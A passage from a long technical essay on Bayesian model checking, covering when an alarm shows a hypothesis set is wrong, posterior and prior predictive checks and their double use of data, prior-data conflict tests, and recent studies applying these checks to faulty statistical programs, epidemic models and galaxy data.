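A drawback of the repair is that when a colleague suggests after twenty defective widgets that the machine is broken, those widgets don't count in favor of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis starts with a posterior of one in a million, it needs 13 more defective widgets to take the lead. Similarly, Einstein's theory would have gained nothing from explaining the orbit of Mercury in 1915, because astronomers had measured the discrepancy long before. Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach lets such evidence count, and many scientists would want that. Unlike the invented coin hypotheses, "99 in 100" and Einstein's theory are not tailored to the exact record. The repaired rule ignores this difference to protect against overfitting, so it is more cautious than necessary when the new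 hypothesis is simple.

### What an alarm is worth

None of these rules specifies when a reasoner should start to look for new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that the search will normally be prompted by a misfit between the data and the current list, which a formal test could detect. Such a test also makes the catch-all easier to handle, because the reasoner needs to estimate only how probable it is that the test detects a misfit if none of the listed hypotheses is true, rather than how probable the whole record is.

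Suppose that a test gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when the true hypothesis is in the set, and an alarm 50 per cent of the time when it isn't. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the set is wrong by 50. If the prior probability of a wrong set was 10 per cent, the probability after an alarm is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 85%

If the prior probability of a wrong set was 0.1 per cent, the same alarm raises it to only about 5 per cent, and bad luck is the more likely explanation. If the test gives no alarm, the odds of a wrong set fall by about half.

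| Probability of a wrong set beforehand | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.98% | 98% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 10% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.05% |

The last row might fit somebody who tests dice from a well-run casino. The first might fit social scientists, if Gelman and Shalizi are right that models in social science are practically never true. An alarm would hardly surprise them, but it would be useful for showing where the model fails. Even without an alarm, the probability of a wrong model would still be 98 per cent.

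Someone in the last row can repeat the test on fresh data. If a second alarm is independent of the first, whether or not the set is wrong, it multiplies the odds by 50 again and raises the probability of a wrong set to 71 per cent. The second alarm may be stronger evidence than the first. For example, the test may detect half of all wrong sets because it always detects some kinds of error and never detects others. An error that has caused one alarm is then certain to cause another, so the second alarm multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability to 83 per cent.

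The figure of 50 per cent is therefore an average over all the ways the set could be wrong, so some of the catch-all's difficulty remains. For example, if the list includes a fair coin, a test that counts heads can detect an unlisted bias but not a coin that alternates between heads and tails. If the test finds no problem, how much that should reassure somebody depends on which of these errors they had thought more probable.

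## How do predictive checks compare a model with its data, and how reliable are they?

Bayesian statisticians usually look for a misfit with a predictive check. They simulate many datasets from the model and see whether the real data look like the simulated data. The model includes the whole set of hypotheses and their probabilities, so the check can show that all the hypotheses fit poorly, even without an alternative to compare them with.

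### Simulating from a fitted model

Most models have parameters, which are unknown numbers such as a coin's chance of heads. Each possible value of the parameters is one hypothesis in the set. The standard check has five steps:

1. Fit the model, which means computing the posterior of its parameters from the real data.
2. Draw a value of the parameters at random from that posterior.
3. Using this value, simulate a replica, a data set of the same size as the real one.
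4. Compute a test statistic on the replica, for example its largest value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times, and see where the statistic of the real data falls among those of the replicas.

The replicas follow the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses by their posterior weights. The share of replicas whose statistic is at least as large as the real one estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

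p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y ) = ∫ P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ ) × P(θ | y) dθ

Here y is the real data, y_rep a replica, T the test statistic and θ the parameters. The integral averages over θ, weighted by the posterior. If p is close to 0 or 1, the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, recommend plotting the replicas as well, because a graph shows how large a discrepancy is and may reveal others that nobody thought to test for.

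### Twenty trials and three switches

The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, whose first author is Gelman, illustrates the check with twenty trials that can each come out as 0 or 1:

1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

The model assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same unknown chance of producing a one. The prior for that chance is uniform. The record has seven ones, so the posterior is Beta(8, 14), with a mean of 0.36.

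The ones and zeros come in long blocks, which suggests that the trials are not independent. If each trial tends to repeat the one before, there should be few switches between 0 and 1. The record has three switches, while replicas from the fitted model have 8.4 on average, and only 2.9 per cent of them have three or fewer.

The total number of ones is not a useful check, because the posterior has already been fitted to it and the replicas then reproduce it. About 59 per cent of the replicas have seven or more ones, so the real total looks ordinary, but any other total would have looked ordinary too. If all twenty trials had been ones, the posterior would have put the chance of a one close to 1, and 51 per cent of the replicas would also have consisted entirely of ones. The number of switches can still reveal a misfit, because the posterior does not depend on the order of the trials.

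The teaching slides *BDA lecture 8a* give the rule that a good test statistic has nearly the same distribution whatever the parameters are. Their example is Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurement of the speed of light, in which he timed a beam 66 times over a round trip of 7,422 metres. If we fit a normal distribution to these times, its variance will match theirs, so the variance is a useless check. The smallest time is a good check, because one of Newcomb's readings is more than six standard deviations below the average and the replicas contain no reading close to it.

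A failed predictive check doesn't identify what is wrong with the model, because several faults can produce the same mismatch. If a sequence of zeros and ones switches between them less often than the model predicts, each trial may influence the next, or the chance of a one may have fallen partway through the experiment. *Posterior predictive checking*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a basketball example in which a shooter makes a long run of shots and then misses a long run. This sequence has only one switch, and either dependence between shots or a drop in the shooter's chance of scoring would fit it.

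### Box's version

The British statistician George Box had proposed a simpler check in 1980. Box simulated replicas from the prior, before the model had learned anything from the data:

p = ∫ P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ ) × P(θ) dθ

The prior predictive distribution differs from the posterior predictive distribution only in averaging over the prior, P(θ), instead of the posterior, P(θ | y). Blei (2011) explains in *Posterior Predictive Checks* that Box split a model's joint probability of parameters and data into P(θ | y) and P(y), using P(θ | y) for estimation and P(y) to criticize the model. The posterior is all that anyone needs to estimate θ if the model is right, but it cannot reveal that the model is wrong. P(y) is the prior predictive distribution, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It is the same P(D) that cancels when we compare two hypotheses with Bayes' rule.

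The prior and posterior checks can disagree in either direction. With the twenty trials, 23 per cent of the replicas from the prior have three switches or fewer, so Box's prior check would not detect a problem. The uniform prior gives substantial probability to chances near 0 or 1, for which few switches are normal. The posterior has ruled out most of those chances, so the posterior check can detect that there are too few switches.

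Gelman and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind, in which 100 measurements have an average of 5.1 and a largest absolute value of 8.1. In the model, each measurement is normally distributed around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior on the mean is uniform between −100,000 and 100,000. The largest absolute value exceeded 8.1 in 149 of 1,000 replicas from the posterior, a p-value of about 15 per cent. Hardly any replica from the prior has a largest absolute value as small as 8.1, because nearly all come from means thousands away from zero. The prior check therefore shows an extreme misfit, though the fitted model describes the measurements well.

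According to Gelman and colleagues, the posterior check treats the prior as "an outmoded first guess", while Box's check treats it as a true description of where parameters come from. The appropriate check depends on what the user wants to predict. Blei quotes an example from the statistician Donald Rubin, in which researchers who have studied several drugs may want a model that fits those drugs, or one that would also fit new drugs from the same population. They have to simulate new drugs only in the second case.

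### From Guttman to discrepancies

Irwin Guttman introduced posterior predictive assessment in 1967. Rubin applied it in 1981 and gave it a formal Bayesian definition in 1984. His premise was that if a model is right, repeating the study should give data similar to the real data in the ways that matter. The user decides which ways matter by choosing the test statistic.

Gelman, then Rubin's doctoral student, came to the method while trying to reconstruct an image of the brain from a scanner's record of about six million gamma rays in 22,464 bins. The usual measure of misfit, chi-squared, was about 30,000 for the best image. Chance alone would hardly ever push it above 23,000, so the model was wrong. But nobody could say what to conclude if a better model brought it down to 22,000 or 20,000. Fitting an image reduces the misfit, and the standard correction for the number of fitted parameters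 doesn't apply because image intensities can't be negative. Simulating replicas from the posterior gave a standard of comparison without such a correction. The paper with Meng and Stern appeared in 1996, after several journals had rejected it.

The paper's main innovation was to let the test statistic depend on the parameters, which makes it a "discrepancy", written D(y; θ). For each draw of θ from the posterior, the user computes the discrepancy for the real data and for the replica. The p-value is the share of draws in which the replica's discrepancy is at least as large as the real data's. This method measures the distance between the data and the model itself, rather than the model's best fit, and is easier to compute.

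The paper applies this to the deaths of insured people aged 35 to 64. The model assumes that the death rate rises faster and faster with age. The p-value was 6.3 per cent, which is only mildly suspicious. The graph was more useful because it showed that the replicas mostly had more deaths than the real data at the later ages. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the insurer had probably turned away some high-risk older people, so the assumption could fail for its customers even if it holds for the population.

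They also reject the likelihoodist view that nobody should give up a model without an alternative. A consumer may refuse a defective product even if it is the only one on sale, and one who buys it anyway will still want to know about the defects.

### Using the data twice

The main criticism of posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice, first to form the posterior and then to test its predictions. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland compares this to testing a classifier on the same data used to build it, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. Because of this double use, p-values tend to be close to one half if the model is true, and can stay there if it is false.

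*Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013) describes an extreme case in which a measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and the quantity measured has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. A reading of 500 is five prior standard deviations from the prior mean. A prior check with the reading itself as the test statistic gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. The posterior check gives 0.49, because after the update the posterior is concentrated near 500. The reading would have to be above 23,000 to bring the posterior p-value down to 0.05. If the model is true, the posterior p-value falls between 0.494 and 0.506 in 95 per cent of experiments.

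Suppose the model is true, meaning that the parameters come from the prior and the data come from those parameters. Someone who knew θ could calculate the ordinary tail probability, which would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over many experiments. The posterior predictive p-value averages this tail probability over the posterior distribution of θ, which pulls it towards 1/2. Teaching notes such as *Model Checking* are therefore wrong to say that the p-value is uniformly distributed under a true model.

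The averaging also limits false alarms. Xiao-Li Meng proved in 1994 that if the model is true, the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most 2α. If numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest tenth of them average 0.05, and no larger group can have an average that low, so a true model can give a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most a tenth of all experiments. In practice such values are usually much rarer. A very small p-value is therefore still strong evidence against a model, but a p-value near one half may be uninformative.

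Gelman and colleagues had noticed the effect themselves in a calculation with 250 observations and a linear model with 200 parameters. Suppose the misfit of the best-fitting parameters is 80. If the model is true, the expected misfit is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so 80 is three standard deviations too high. If we instead use the discrepancy from each drawn θ, the standard deviation of the comparison is 30, and 80 is only one standard deviation too high. They defend this result by arguing that an excess of 30 is small next to 250 observations and may not affect any practical conclusion.

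Two papers published in 2000 gave the criticism its standard form. In one, James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valérie Ventura showed that the p-values can remain too cautious no matter how large the sample is. In the other, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger proposed replacements.

### Remedies

Bayarri and Berger's partial posterior removes what the model learned from the test statistic. It divides the likelihood of the data by the likelihood of the statistic alone:

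partial posterior of θ ∝ P(θ) × P(y | θ) / P( T(y) | θ )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The user then simulates replicas from the partial posterior instead of the full one. If the test statistic for the twenty trials is the total number of ones, the division removes all the information about θ that the data provided, because the posterior depends on the data only through that total. This leaves the uniform prior, under which all totals from 0 to 20 are equally probable. If all the trials had been ones, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 5 per cent, instead of 51 per cent under the full posterior. If the statistic is the number of switches, the division removes only part of the information.

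An even sharper check compares this record only with sequences that also have seven ones. The model makes all 77,520 of these orders equally probable, whatever the chance of a one, and only 164 of them have three switches or fewer. Gelman and colleagues let the user make such a check by holding chosen features of the data fixed in every replica. The table shows how much the choice of replicas matters.

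| Source of the replicas | Share with three switches or fewer |
|---|---|
| Prior | 23% |
| Posterior | 2.9% |
| Partial posterior | 0.8% |
| Independent trials with exactly seven ones | 0.2% |

The last method has no unknown parameter to fit, so it uses the data only once. But it requires a statistic that accounts for everything unknown about the model, and complicated models rarely have one. The partial posterior is more general, but it requires the probability of the test statistic for each value of θ, which can be hard to calculate.

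A simpler remedy is to split the data, fit the model to one part and test it on the other. The first ten of the twenty trials have five ones, so the posterior after them is Beta(6, 6). The last ten trials have one switch, and the fitted model gives one switch or none a probability of 4.6 per cent. This is a valid p-value, but it is weaker evidence against the model than the p-values from the partial posterior or the fixed total, because the test used only half the data. Splitting the data also makes the total number of ones informative again. The last ten trials have two ones, and the fitted model gives two or fewer a probability of 12 per cent. If data are plentiful, testing on only part of them hardly matters, and Blei answers the objection about using the data twice by testing on held-out data. Cross-validation wastes less data by leaving out each part in turn, but it requires fitting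 the model many times.

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, correct the original p-value. They simulate many data sets from the model, calculate a p-value for each in the usual way, and see how extreme the real p-value is among them. In the example with the reading of 500, only about 3 in 10 million simulated data sets would have a p-value as low as 0.49, even though 0.49 looks harmless. The correction therefore gives the same result as the prior check. It takes more computation, because the user has to fit the model again for every simulated data set.

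Drawing a single θ from the posterior and calculating the ordinary tail probability for that value also gives a p-value with the right distribution, and it takes little computation. If the model is true, the drawn θ and the data have the same joint distribution as the true θ and the data, so the p-value needs no correction. But the result depends partly on the random draw, so two analysts with the same data and model may reach different conclusions.

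### Gelman and Greenland

Gelman does not think the clustering near one half is a fault. *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, an email exchange that Gelman published, sets out his disagreement with Greenland. But both believe that practically all the models in their fields are false, and both say they want to understand how a model fails rather than prove it false.

Greenland judges a p-value by how it behaves in repeated use. A test based on it should reject a true model no more often than its stated error rate, and reject false models as often as possible. The posterior predictive p-value doesn't meet this standard, so Greenland would use it only after recalibration. Gelman replies that the goal behind this standard has never come up in hundreds of applied problems. Gelman treats the p-value only as the probability, given the model and the data, that a replicated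 dataset will be more extreme than the real one. Gelman denies that this uses the data twice in any meaningful sense, since one could equally say that y² uses y twice.

Gelman and Greenland disagree most clearly about the reading of 500. Gelman says that the prior was vague, the reading outweighs it, and predictions from the posterior are fine, so a p-value near one half is the right answer. Greenland takes the same reading as evidence that something is badly wrong, perhaps a misplaced decimal point, fraudulent data, or mistaken background knowledge behind the prior. He would want to know this before combining the prior with the data, and asks why anybody would use inferences "contaminated by a discredited prior".

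Gelman answered that the right check depends on what the model is for. Suppose a model covers many groups, such as schools, and assumes that each group has its own average and that these averages follow a common distribution. With plenty of data from each group, the model may predict new observations from the same groups very well even if the common distribution is wrong, yet predict poorly for new groups. It will then pass a check that simulates new observations in the existing groups but fail one that simulates new groups. Greenland proposed always reporting a prior or recalibrated check beside the raw one. Gelman thought this was often a good idea but refused to make it a rule, partly because nobody can simulate from a prior that is flat over an infinite range.

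In *Understanding posterior p-values* (2013), his blog post about the paper with the two examples, Gelman concedes to the critics that the posterior check seems inappropriate in one example. In the other, he considers the low power desirable. He concludes that the relevance of the p-value depends on the application.

Gelman's view seems right for somebody improving a model they already know is false. A tail probability of 3 per cent for the switches gives them a reason to look at the order of the trials, and its exact frequency in a long series of experiments hardly matters. Somebody who wants to know whether the hypothesis set is wrong or the data are a fluke needs what Greenland asks for, which is how often the test gives a false alarm and how often it misses a wrong set. The raw p-value sets an upper limit on the false alarm rate but does not indicate the rate of misses.

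Gelman and colleagues also say that there is no need to adjust for the number of discrepancies tested, since each describes only one aspect of the fit. Checking twenty aspects of a model in order to improve it is harmless, but if the user treats any one failure as an alarm, twenty checks give twenty chances of a false alarm.

### Planting faults in programs

Two studies from 2026 measured how often such checks detect models that the researchers knew to be wrong. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied statistical models that language models write as computer programs, which may run without errors and still be wrong about the data. They wrote 20 specifications, each with a correct program, a faulty one and a way of generating data. The faulty programs all ran, and their faults were of 14 kinds. Each specification had ten random data sets, for a total of 200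 cases.

They then compared several diagnostics:

- Unit tests check that a program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format.
- Sampler diagnostics check whether the algorithm that draws from the posterior has explored it properly.
- Simulation-based calibration draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and checks that the fitted posterior recovers them at the right rate.
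- Posterior predictive checks compared features such as the mean, the standard deviation, the largest value and the number of zeros, and raised an alarm if either tail probability was below 1 per cent.
- The held-out test raised an alarm if a program gave new data a clearly worse log score than the correct program did.

| Diagnostic | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
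| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out test | 59% | 0% |
| Last three together | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged correct and faulty programs equally often, so it could not distinguish them. This is expected, because it tests whether the computation agrees with the model and doesn't use the real data. A wrong model can therefore pass if it is computed correctly.

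The zero in the fourth row illustrates the clustering of tail probabilities near one half. Xu and colleagues write that the tail probability is approximately uniform if the model is correct. If so, four two-sided checks at that threshold should have raised a false alarm for between 2 and 8 per cent of the correct programs, but they raised none. The checks were more conservative than the threshold implies, and may have missed some faults as a result.

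The checks caught different faults, as a selection shows:

| Fault | Diagnostic that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Model allows too little variation in counts | Standard deviation of the replicas |
| Model ignores an excess of zeros | Number of zeros |
| Normal distribution for data with outliers | Largest value, held-out test |
| Independent observations assumed for a time series | Correlation between successive values |
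| Relevant variable left out | Held-out test |
| Prior for a slope concentrated in the wrong place | Held-out test |
| Model in a form that the algorithm cannot explore | Sampler diagnostics |

The fourth row shows the problem of the switches in a different setting. The hardest fault to detect was a mistake in how a program turned its predictions into probabilities. The diagnostics together caught it in only 26 per cent of cases, because the faulty program often still reproduced the features that the checks examined. In 56 per cent of cases, they caught a model that treated changing volatility as constant.

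The 88 per cent is an upper bound, because the held-out test compares each program with the correct one, which nobody has in practice. Without any reference program, the other diagnostics found 62 per cent of the faults. Comparing the program with a simple classical regression raised this to 68 per cent, and comparing it with the best of a small library of standard models raised it to 78 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from having rival models, even standard ones chosen by a computer. The researchers planted faults that they knew to be common, so the figures give little evidence of how well the diagnostics find errors that nobody has imagined.

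Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write programs from scratch. Between 15 and 47 per cent of the programs that ran were wrong for their data. The models then tried to repair their own faulty programs. The two weakest could not use any feedback. The other seven succeeded 84 per cent of the time with the diagnostics, 46 per cent with no information, and 36 per cent when they were told only that the program had passed its unit tests. This supports Gelman's view of what a check is good for, since a description of the misfit helped the language models find a better statistical model. But the description doesn't always identify the cause. Too much variation in the data, a parameter confined to too narrow a range and a prior in the wrong place all produce replicas with too little spread, and the diagnostics often confused the three.

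### Epidemics on a computer and on an island

Epidemic models are often easy to simulate but too complicated for anyone to calculate P(D), the probability of the data. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, train a neural network on 2,000 simulated epidemics to estimate P(D), then find what share of simulated epidemics have a lower P(D) than the real one. This is Box's prior check with P(D) as the test statistic.

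The first experiment simulated 1,000 outbreaks in a population of 100 from a standard model in which people are susceptible, then infected, then recovered. It tested this model and four others at the 5 per cent level, with a correction for running five tests. The test rejected the true model in 3.6 per cent of the outbreaks. The rejection rate was 42 per cent for a model in which the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infected, 42 per cent for one in which nobody recovers, and 35 per cent for one with an incubation period. It was only 3.7 per cent for a model in which people can lose their immunity. If they lose it very slowly, this model predicts almost the same outbreak as the true one. Even for clearly different mechanisms, ten observations from one small outbreak were usually too few to reveal the mistake.

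Chatha and colleagues also fitted each model and measured the average squared difference between its replicas and the data. The model with a constant risk of infection had the smallest error in 90 per cent of the trials, the model without recovery had it in the other 10 per cent, and the true model never did. They present this as a pitfall of relying on posterior predictive checks alone, but the squared error is not a p-value. Predicting variable outbreaks increases a model's error even if outbreaks really are that variable, whereas a p-value would compare the error with what we should expect if the model were true. The result is a good reason not to choose between models by this error, but it doesn't show that the tail probabilities are misleading.

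Chatha and colleagues also used real data, from an influenza epidemic on the remote island of Tristan da Cunha in 1971. After a ship brought the virus, 273 of the 284 islanders fell ill, and 92 of them fell ill twice. The paper compared six explanations of the second attacks, such as a mutation of the virus or a delay before immunity sets in, and added a baseline model in which a second infection is impossible. At the 5 per cent level, after correction for seven tests, they could not reject any of the models, including the baseline. Comparing the values of P(D), however, gave strong evidence against the baseline relative to most of the other models.

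The choice of data explains part of this failure. The test used three-day averages of new cases, which don't record who fell ill. A model without reinfection can produce a curve of that shape by chance. But the model gives zero probability to anyone catching the disease twice, so a count of the people who did would have refuted it, provided the diagnoses were right.

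## Is the hypothesis set wrong, or only the prior weights on it?

Box's prior check compares the real data with data simulated from the prior. A model can fail it because no hypothesis in the set fits the data, or because one does but the prior gave it very little probability. More data usually fixes only the second problem, so anyone whose model fails needs to know which problem it has before deciding whether to collect more data or look for new hypotheses. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) proposes a separate test for each.

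### Splitting the probability of the data

The tests rely on a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the parameter. If coin flips are independent and the bias is unknown, the number of heads is sufficient. Once you know that seven of twenty flips were heads, the order of the flips gives no more information about the bias. The complete record is also sufficient, so Evans and Moshonov use the smallest sufficient summary, here called T. The remainder is everything about the data that T leaves out, such as the order of the flips.

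The joint probability of the parameter θ and the data D then splits into three factors:

P(θ, D) = P(D | T) × P(T) × P(θ | T)

- P(D | T) is the probability of the remainder. It is the same for every value of θ, so the prior has no effect on it, and it can be used to test the set.
- P(T) is the prior predictive probability of the sufficient statistic. It can be used to test the prior.
- P(θ | T) is the posterior, which is for estimating θ.

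Box's P(D) is the product of the first two factors, so a low value doesn't show which of them is responsible.

The twenty trials with seven ones and three switches illustrated a test on the remainder. All 77,520 orders of seven ones are equally probable whatever the chance of a one, and only 0.2 per cent of them have three or fewer switches. To test the prior, Evans and Moshonov add up the prior predictive probabilities of all values of T that are no more probable than the observed value. In their example, somebody expects a coin to land heads about one time in five, with a Beta(5, 20) prior, and flips it ten times. Nine heads give a tail probability of about 0.0001, and one head gives 0.74. If the prior is uniform, all eleven possible counts are equally probable, so no count can conflict with it.

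The set has to be tested first. If no hypothesis fits, it makes no sense to ask whether the prior favoured the right ones.

### Twenty measurements

Suppose someone takes 20 measurements of a quantity with an instrument whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Their prior for the quantity is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the measurements is a sufficient statistic for the quantity, and the rest of the data is the scatter of the measurements around that average.

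The average has a prior predictive variance of 1 + 1/20, because both the quantity and the errors are uncertain. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.025. If the observed average is 5, it lies 4.9 standard deviations from the prior mean, and a deviation at least that large has a probability of about one in a million. The scatter of the measurements may still be ordinary. The sum of their squared differences from the average should be about 19, give or take 6, whatever the true quantity is. If it is 19, the set contains hypotheses that fit the data well, but the prior gave them very little weight.

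Now suppose the average is 0.1 and the sum of squares is 80. The prior predicted the average well. But every hypothesis in the set assumes errors with a standard deviation of 1, and so gives a sum of 80 or more a probability of about two in a billion. Changing the prior weights would not make that sum any more probable.

The table also shows what happens if Box's check is run on the whole record, using its probability density as the test statistic.

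| Average | Sum of squares | Test of the prior | Test of the set | Box's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 0.000001 | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 42.8 | 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.92 | 2 × 10^−9 | 4 × 10^−9 |

Box's check gives the first two records the same result, though one has a badly weighted prior and the other has errors that are too large for the model. It also makes the conflict in the first record look much weaker, because it combines the surprising average with nineteen dimensions of ordinary scatter.

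Evans (2007), in *Comment*, also objects in principle that people who use a prior to express belief claim that the data came from one of the hypotheses, not from their average. The right test of the set is therefore whether the data are unsurprising under at least one hypothesis.

### When a conflict can be ignored

In the first row of the table, the prior pulls the estimate from 5 to 4.76, a shift slightly larger than the posterior standard deviation of 0.22. With 2,000 measurements and the same average, the estimate would be 4.998, but the test would still raise an alarm because the average would be almost exactly 5 standard deviations from the prior mean. *A limit result for the prior predictive* shows that in large samples the test measures how far the true value lies in the tails of the prior. More data therefore makes the conflict's effect on the estimate negligible but doesn't remove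 the conflict.

Evans and Moshonov therefore suggest that, after an alarm, the analyst compare the conclusions with those from a prior that cannot conflict with the data. For the coin that landed heads nine times out of ten, the most probable bias is 0.39 under the Beta(5, 20) prior and 0.9 under a uniform one. The gap is at most 23/(23 + n) after n flips, so after 2,277 flips it is below 0.01 however the coin lands.

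The test of the prior also depends on how the experimenter planned to collect the data. Suppose the prior is uniform and a coin lands heads once in 100 flips, on the last one. The tail probability is 1 if the plan was to flip 100 times, but 0.01 if the plan was to flip until the first head. The posterior is the same in both cases. Evans and Moshonov defend the difference in tail probability by pointing out that somebody who flips until the first head must assume heads is possible, so a prior that gives weight to every interval near zero is not really sensible. It is still odd that a test of beliefs about the coin depends on the experimenter's intentions, so a borderline result deserves some caution.

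### Did belief move further than expected?

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, test the prior by how much the data change it. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

KL(D) = ∫ P(θ | D) × log[ P(θ | D) / P(θ) ] dθ

They then simulate many data sets from the prior, update on each, and find how often belief moves at least as far as it did with the real data. A vague prior should change a lot, so a large move is a warning sign only if few of the simulated moves are as large.

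With the twenty measurements, the prior implies an average move of 2.2 bits, but measurements that average 5 produce a move of 17.9 bits. The tail probability is again one in a million, because in this model both tests depend only on how far the measurements' average is from the prior mean. The scatter doesn't affect the posterior, so it doesn't affect this test either, which is appropriate for a test of the prior.

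The two tests can disagree in other models. Evans and Moshonov's test compares densities, so for a continuous measurement its result can change with the scale, as it did under Gillies's rule. Nott and colleagues' test doesn't depend on the scale, but one version of it uses the largest increase in belief at any single value instead of the average. In that version, 100 heads in 100 flips conflicts with a uniform prior for the coin's bias, with a tail probability of 0.02, even though that prior makes every count of heads equally probable. Nott and colleagues concede that this result seems strange.

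*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to check the prior for a particular fault. The user adds a parameter that changes the prior in one respect, such as the thickness of its tails, and calculates how quickly the probability of the data would rise if that parameter changed a little. If it would rise much faster than expected under the prior, that suggests the prior is wrong in that respect.

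### Sets of priors and several sources of evidence

An expert often can't justify one exact prior. In *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, Wang, Evans and Nott (2025) use a set of priors made up of every curve between a lower and an upper bound, rescaled to have an area of one. Their test reports a conflict only if every prior in the set conflicts with the data, which rarely happens when the set is wide.

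They illustrate a related problem with the counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The model is a Poisson distribution, which has equal mean and variance, but these counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. The total is a sufficient statistic for the Poisson mean, so once the total is known, the way the events are divided among the observations doesn't depend on that mean. Given a total of five events, the probability that all of them fall in the same observation is 1/625, or 0.0016.

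Wang and colleagues' method is for models that people can simulate but whose likelihood they can't calculate. To test a Poisson model, it first updates on the variance and then checks whether the average is surprising. With the two priors at the bounds of the set, the tail probabilities were 0.003 and 0.039, which indicates a problem. When they tested the whole set of priors at once, the tail probability was 0.79, because uncertainty about the prior hid the fault in the model. They recommend using the bounds for this kind of test, since uncertainty about the prior has no bearing on whether the Poisson distribution is right.

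Evidence synthesis, which combines several data sources to estimate something that nobody can observe directly, raises a similar problem. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* explains that the priors, the assumed form of the likelihood and the data sources can all conflict with one another. The usual test splits the model at a shared quantity and estimates that quantity twice, once from the data that bear on it directly and once from everything else. Suppose the share of influenza infections that lead to hospital admission is estimated at 4 per cent from hospital records, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and at 2 per cent from the other sources, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference is 3.4 times its standard deviation, so either at least one source or assumption is wrong or something very improbable has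 happened.

Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, combine this splitting with the tests for particular faults. They aim to identify the kind of conflict, since comparing two estimates shows only that they differ. Their method detected inconsistencies between data sources in simulations, and they also applied it to a model of influenza severity.

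### Can one parameter value fit all the data?

The same idea works within a single data set. Suppose that the first ten of the 20 measurements average 4.2 and the last ten average 5.8, and that the scatter within each half is exactly as large as expected. The overall sum of squares is then 30.8, which has a tail probability of about 4 per cent, so the test of scatter gives only weak evidence of a problem. But the two averages differ by 3.6 standard errors, which has a probability of about 0.0003. The test of scatter is less sensitive to this shift because it covers every way the measurements could vary, not just a difference between the halves.

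Breitman (2026), in *When precise inference is wrong*, applies this to models of the first galaxies. The method fits one part of the data alone, then the other part alone, and then both together, always with the same model and prior. If one parameter value can serve both parts, the joint fit should be almost as good as the separate ones. The loss of fit is measured by a statistic called suspiciousness:

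log S = ⟨log L_AB⟩ − ⟨log L_A⟩ − ⟨log L_B⟩

L_A and L_B are the likelihoods of the two parts, L_AB is their joint likelihood, and angle brackets denote averages over the posterior from the corresponding fit. A strongly negative value means the joint fit is a compromise that neither part supports. With a very wide prior, log S is −5.9 for the two halves of the measurements, which the standard conversion turns back into 3.6 standard deviations.

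Breitman's first data, upper limits on a radio signal from early hydrogen, were too weak to reveal any conflict. Breitman then used real galaxy counts from the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, split at redshift 10 so that one part contained the galaxies whose light is oldest. The model could not fit both parts with the same parameters. The older galaxies required a star formation rate about three times as high, and the two parts disagreed by 5.0 standard deviations. The disagreement fell to 2.1 when Breitman doubled the error bars on the older galaxies, whose true uncertainties are debatable. The model's failure to fit both parts was also visible in a plot of the fits.

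In the other main test, the wrong model appeared to fit. Breitman simulated the radio signal that the Square Kilometre Array, a telescope under construction, might receive from hydrogen in an early universe with two kinds of galaxy. A model with only one kind reproduced the signal well, and it passed a chi-squared test in 35 of 50 simulations with added noise. But it did so by making its galaxies ten times too bright in X-rays. When Breitman split the signal at redshift 10, log S was −7.45 for the wrong model and 0.80 for the right one. None of 150 noisy simulations analysed with the right model gave a value that low. The disagreement is therefore at least 2.7 standard deviations, and about 3.4 by extrapolation.

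A direct comparison of P(D) also strongly favoured the right model, but only because that model was available to compare. The consistency test works without a rival model, but it requires a good choice of how to divide the data. Breitman tried four ways of dividing the simulated data, and only two exposed the wrong model. Trying many divisions also raises the chance of a false alarm. A flexible model can fit every part with the same wrong parameters, and then no division will reveal the error.

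An alarm doesn't show that the hypothesis set is wrong, either. Some parameters of the wrong model ended up at the edges of the range the prior allowed, so a different prior might have changed the result.

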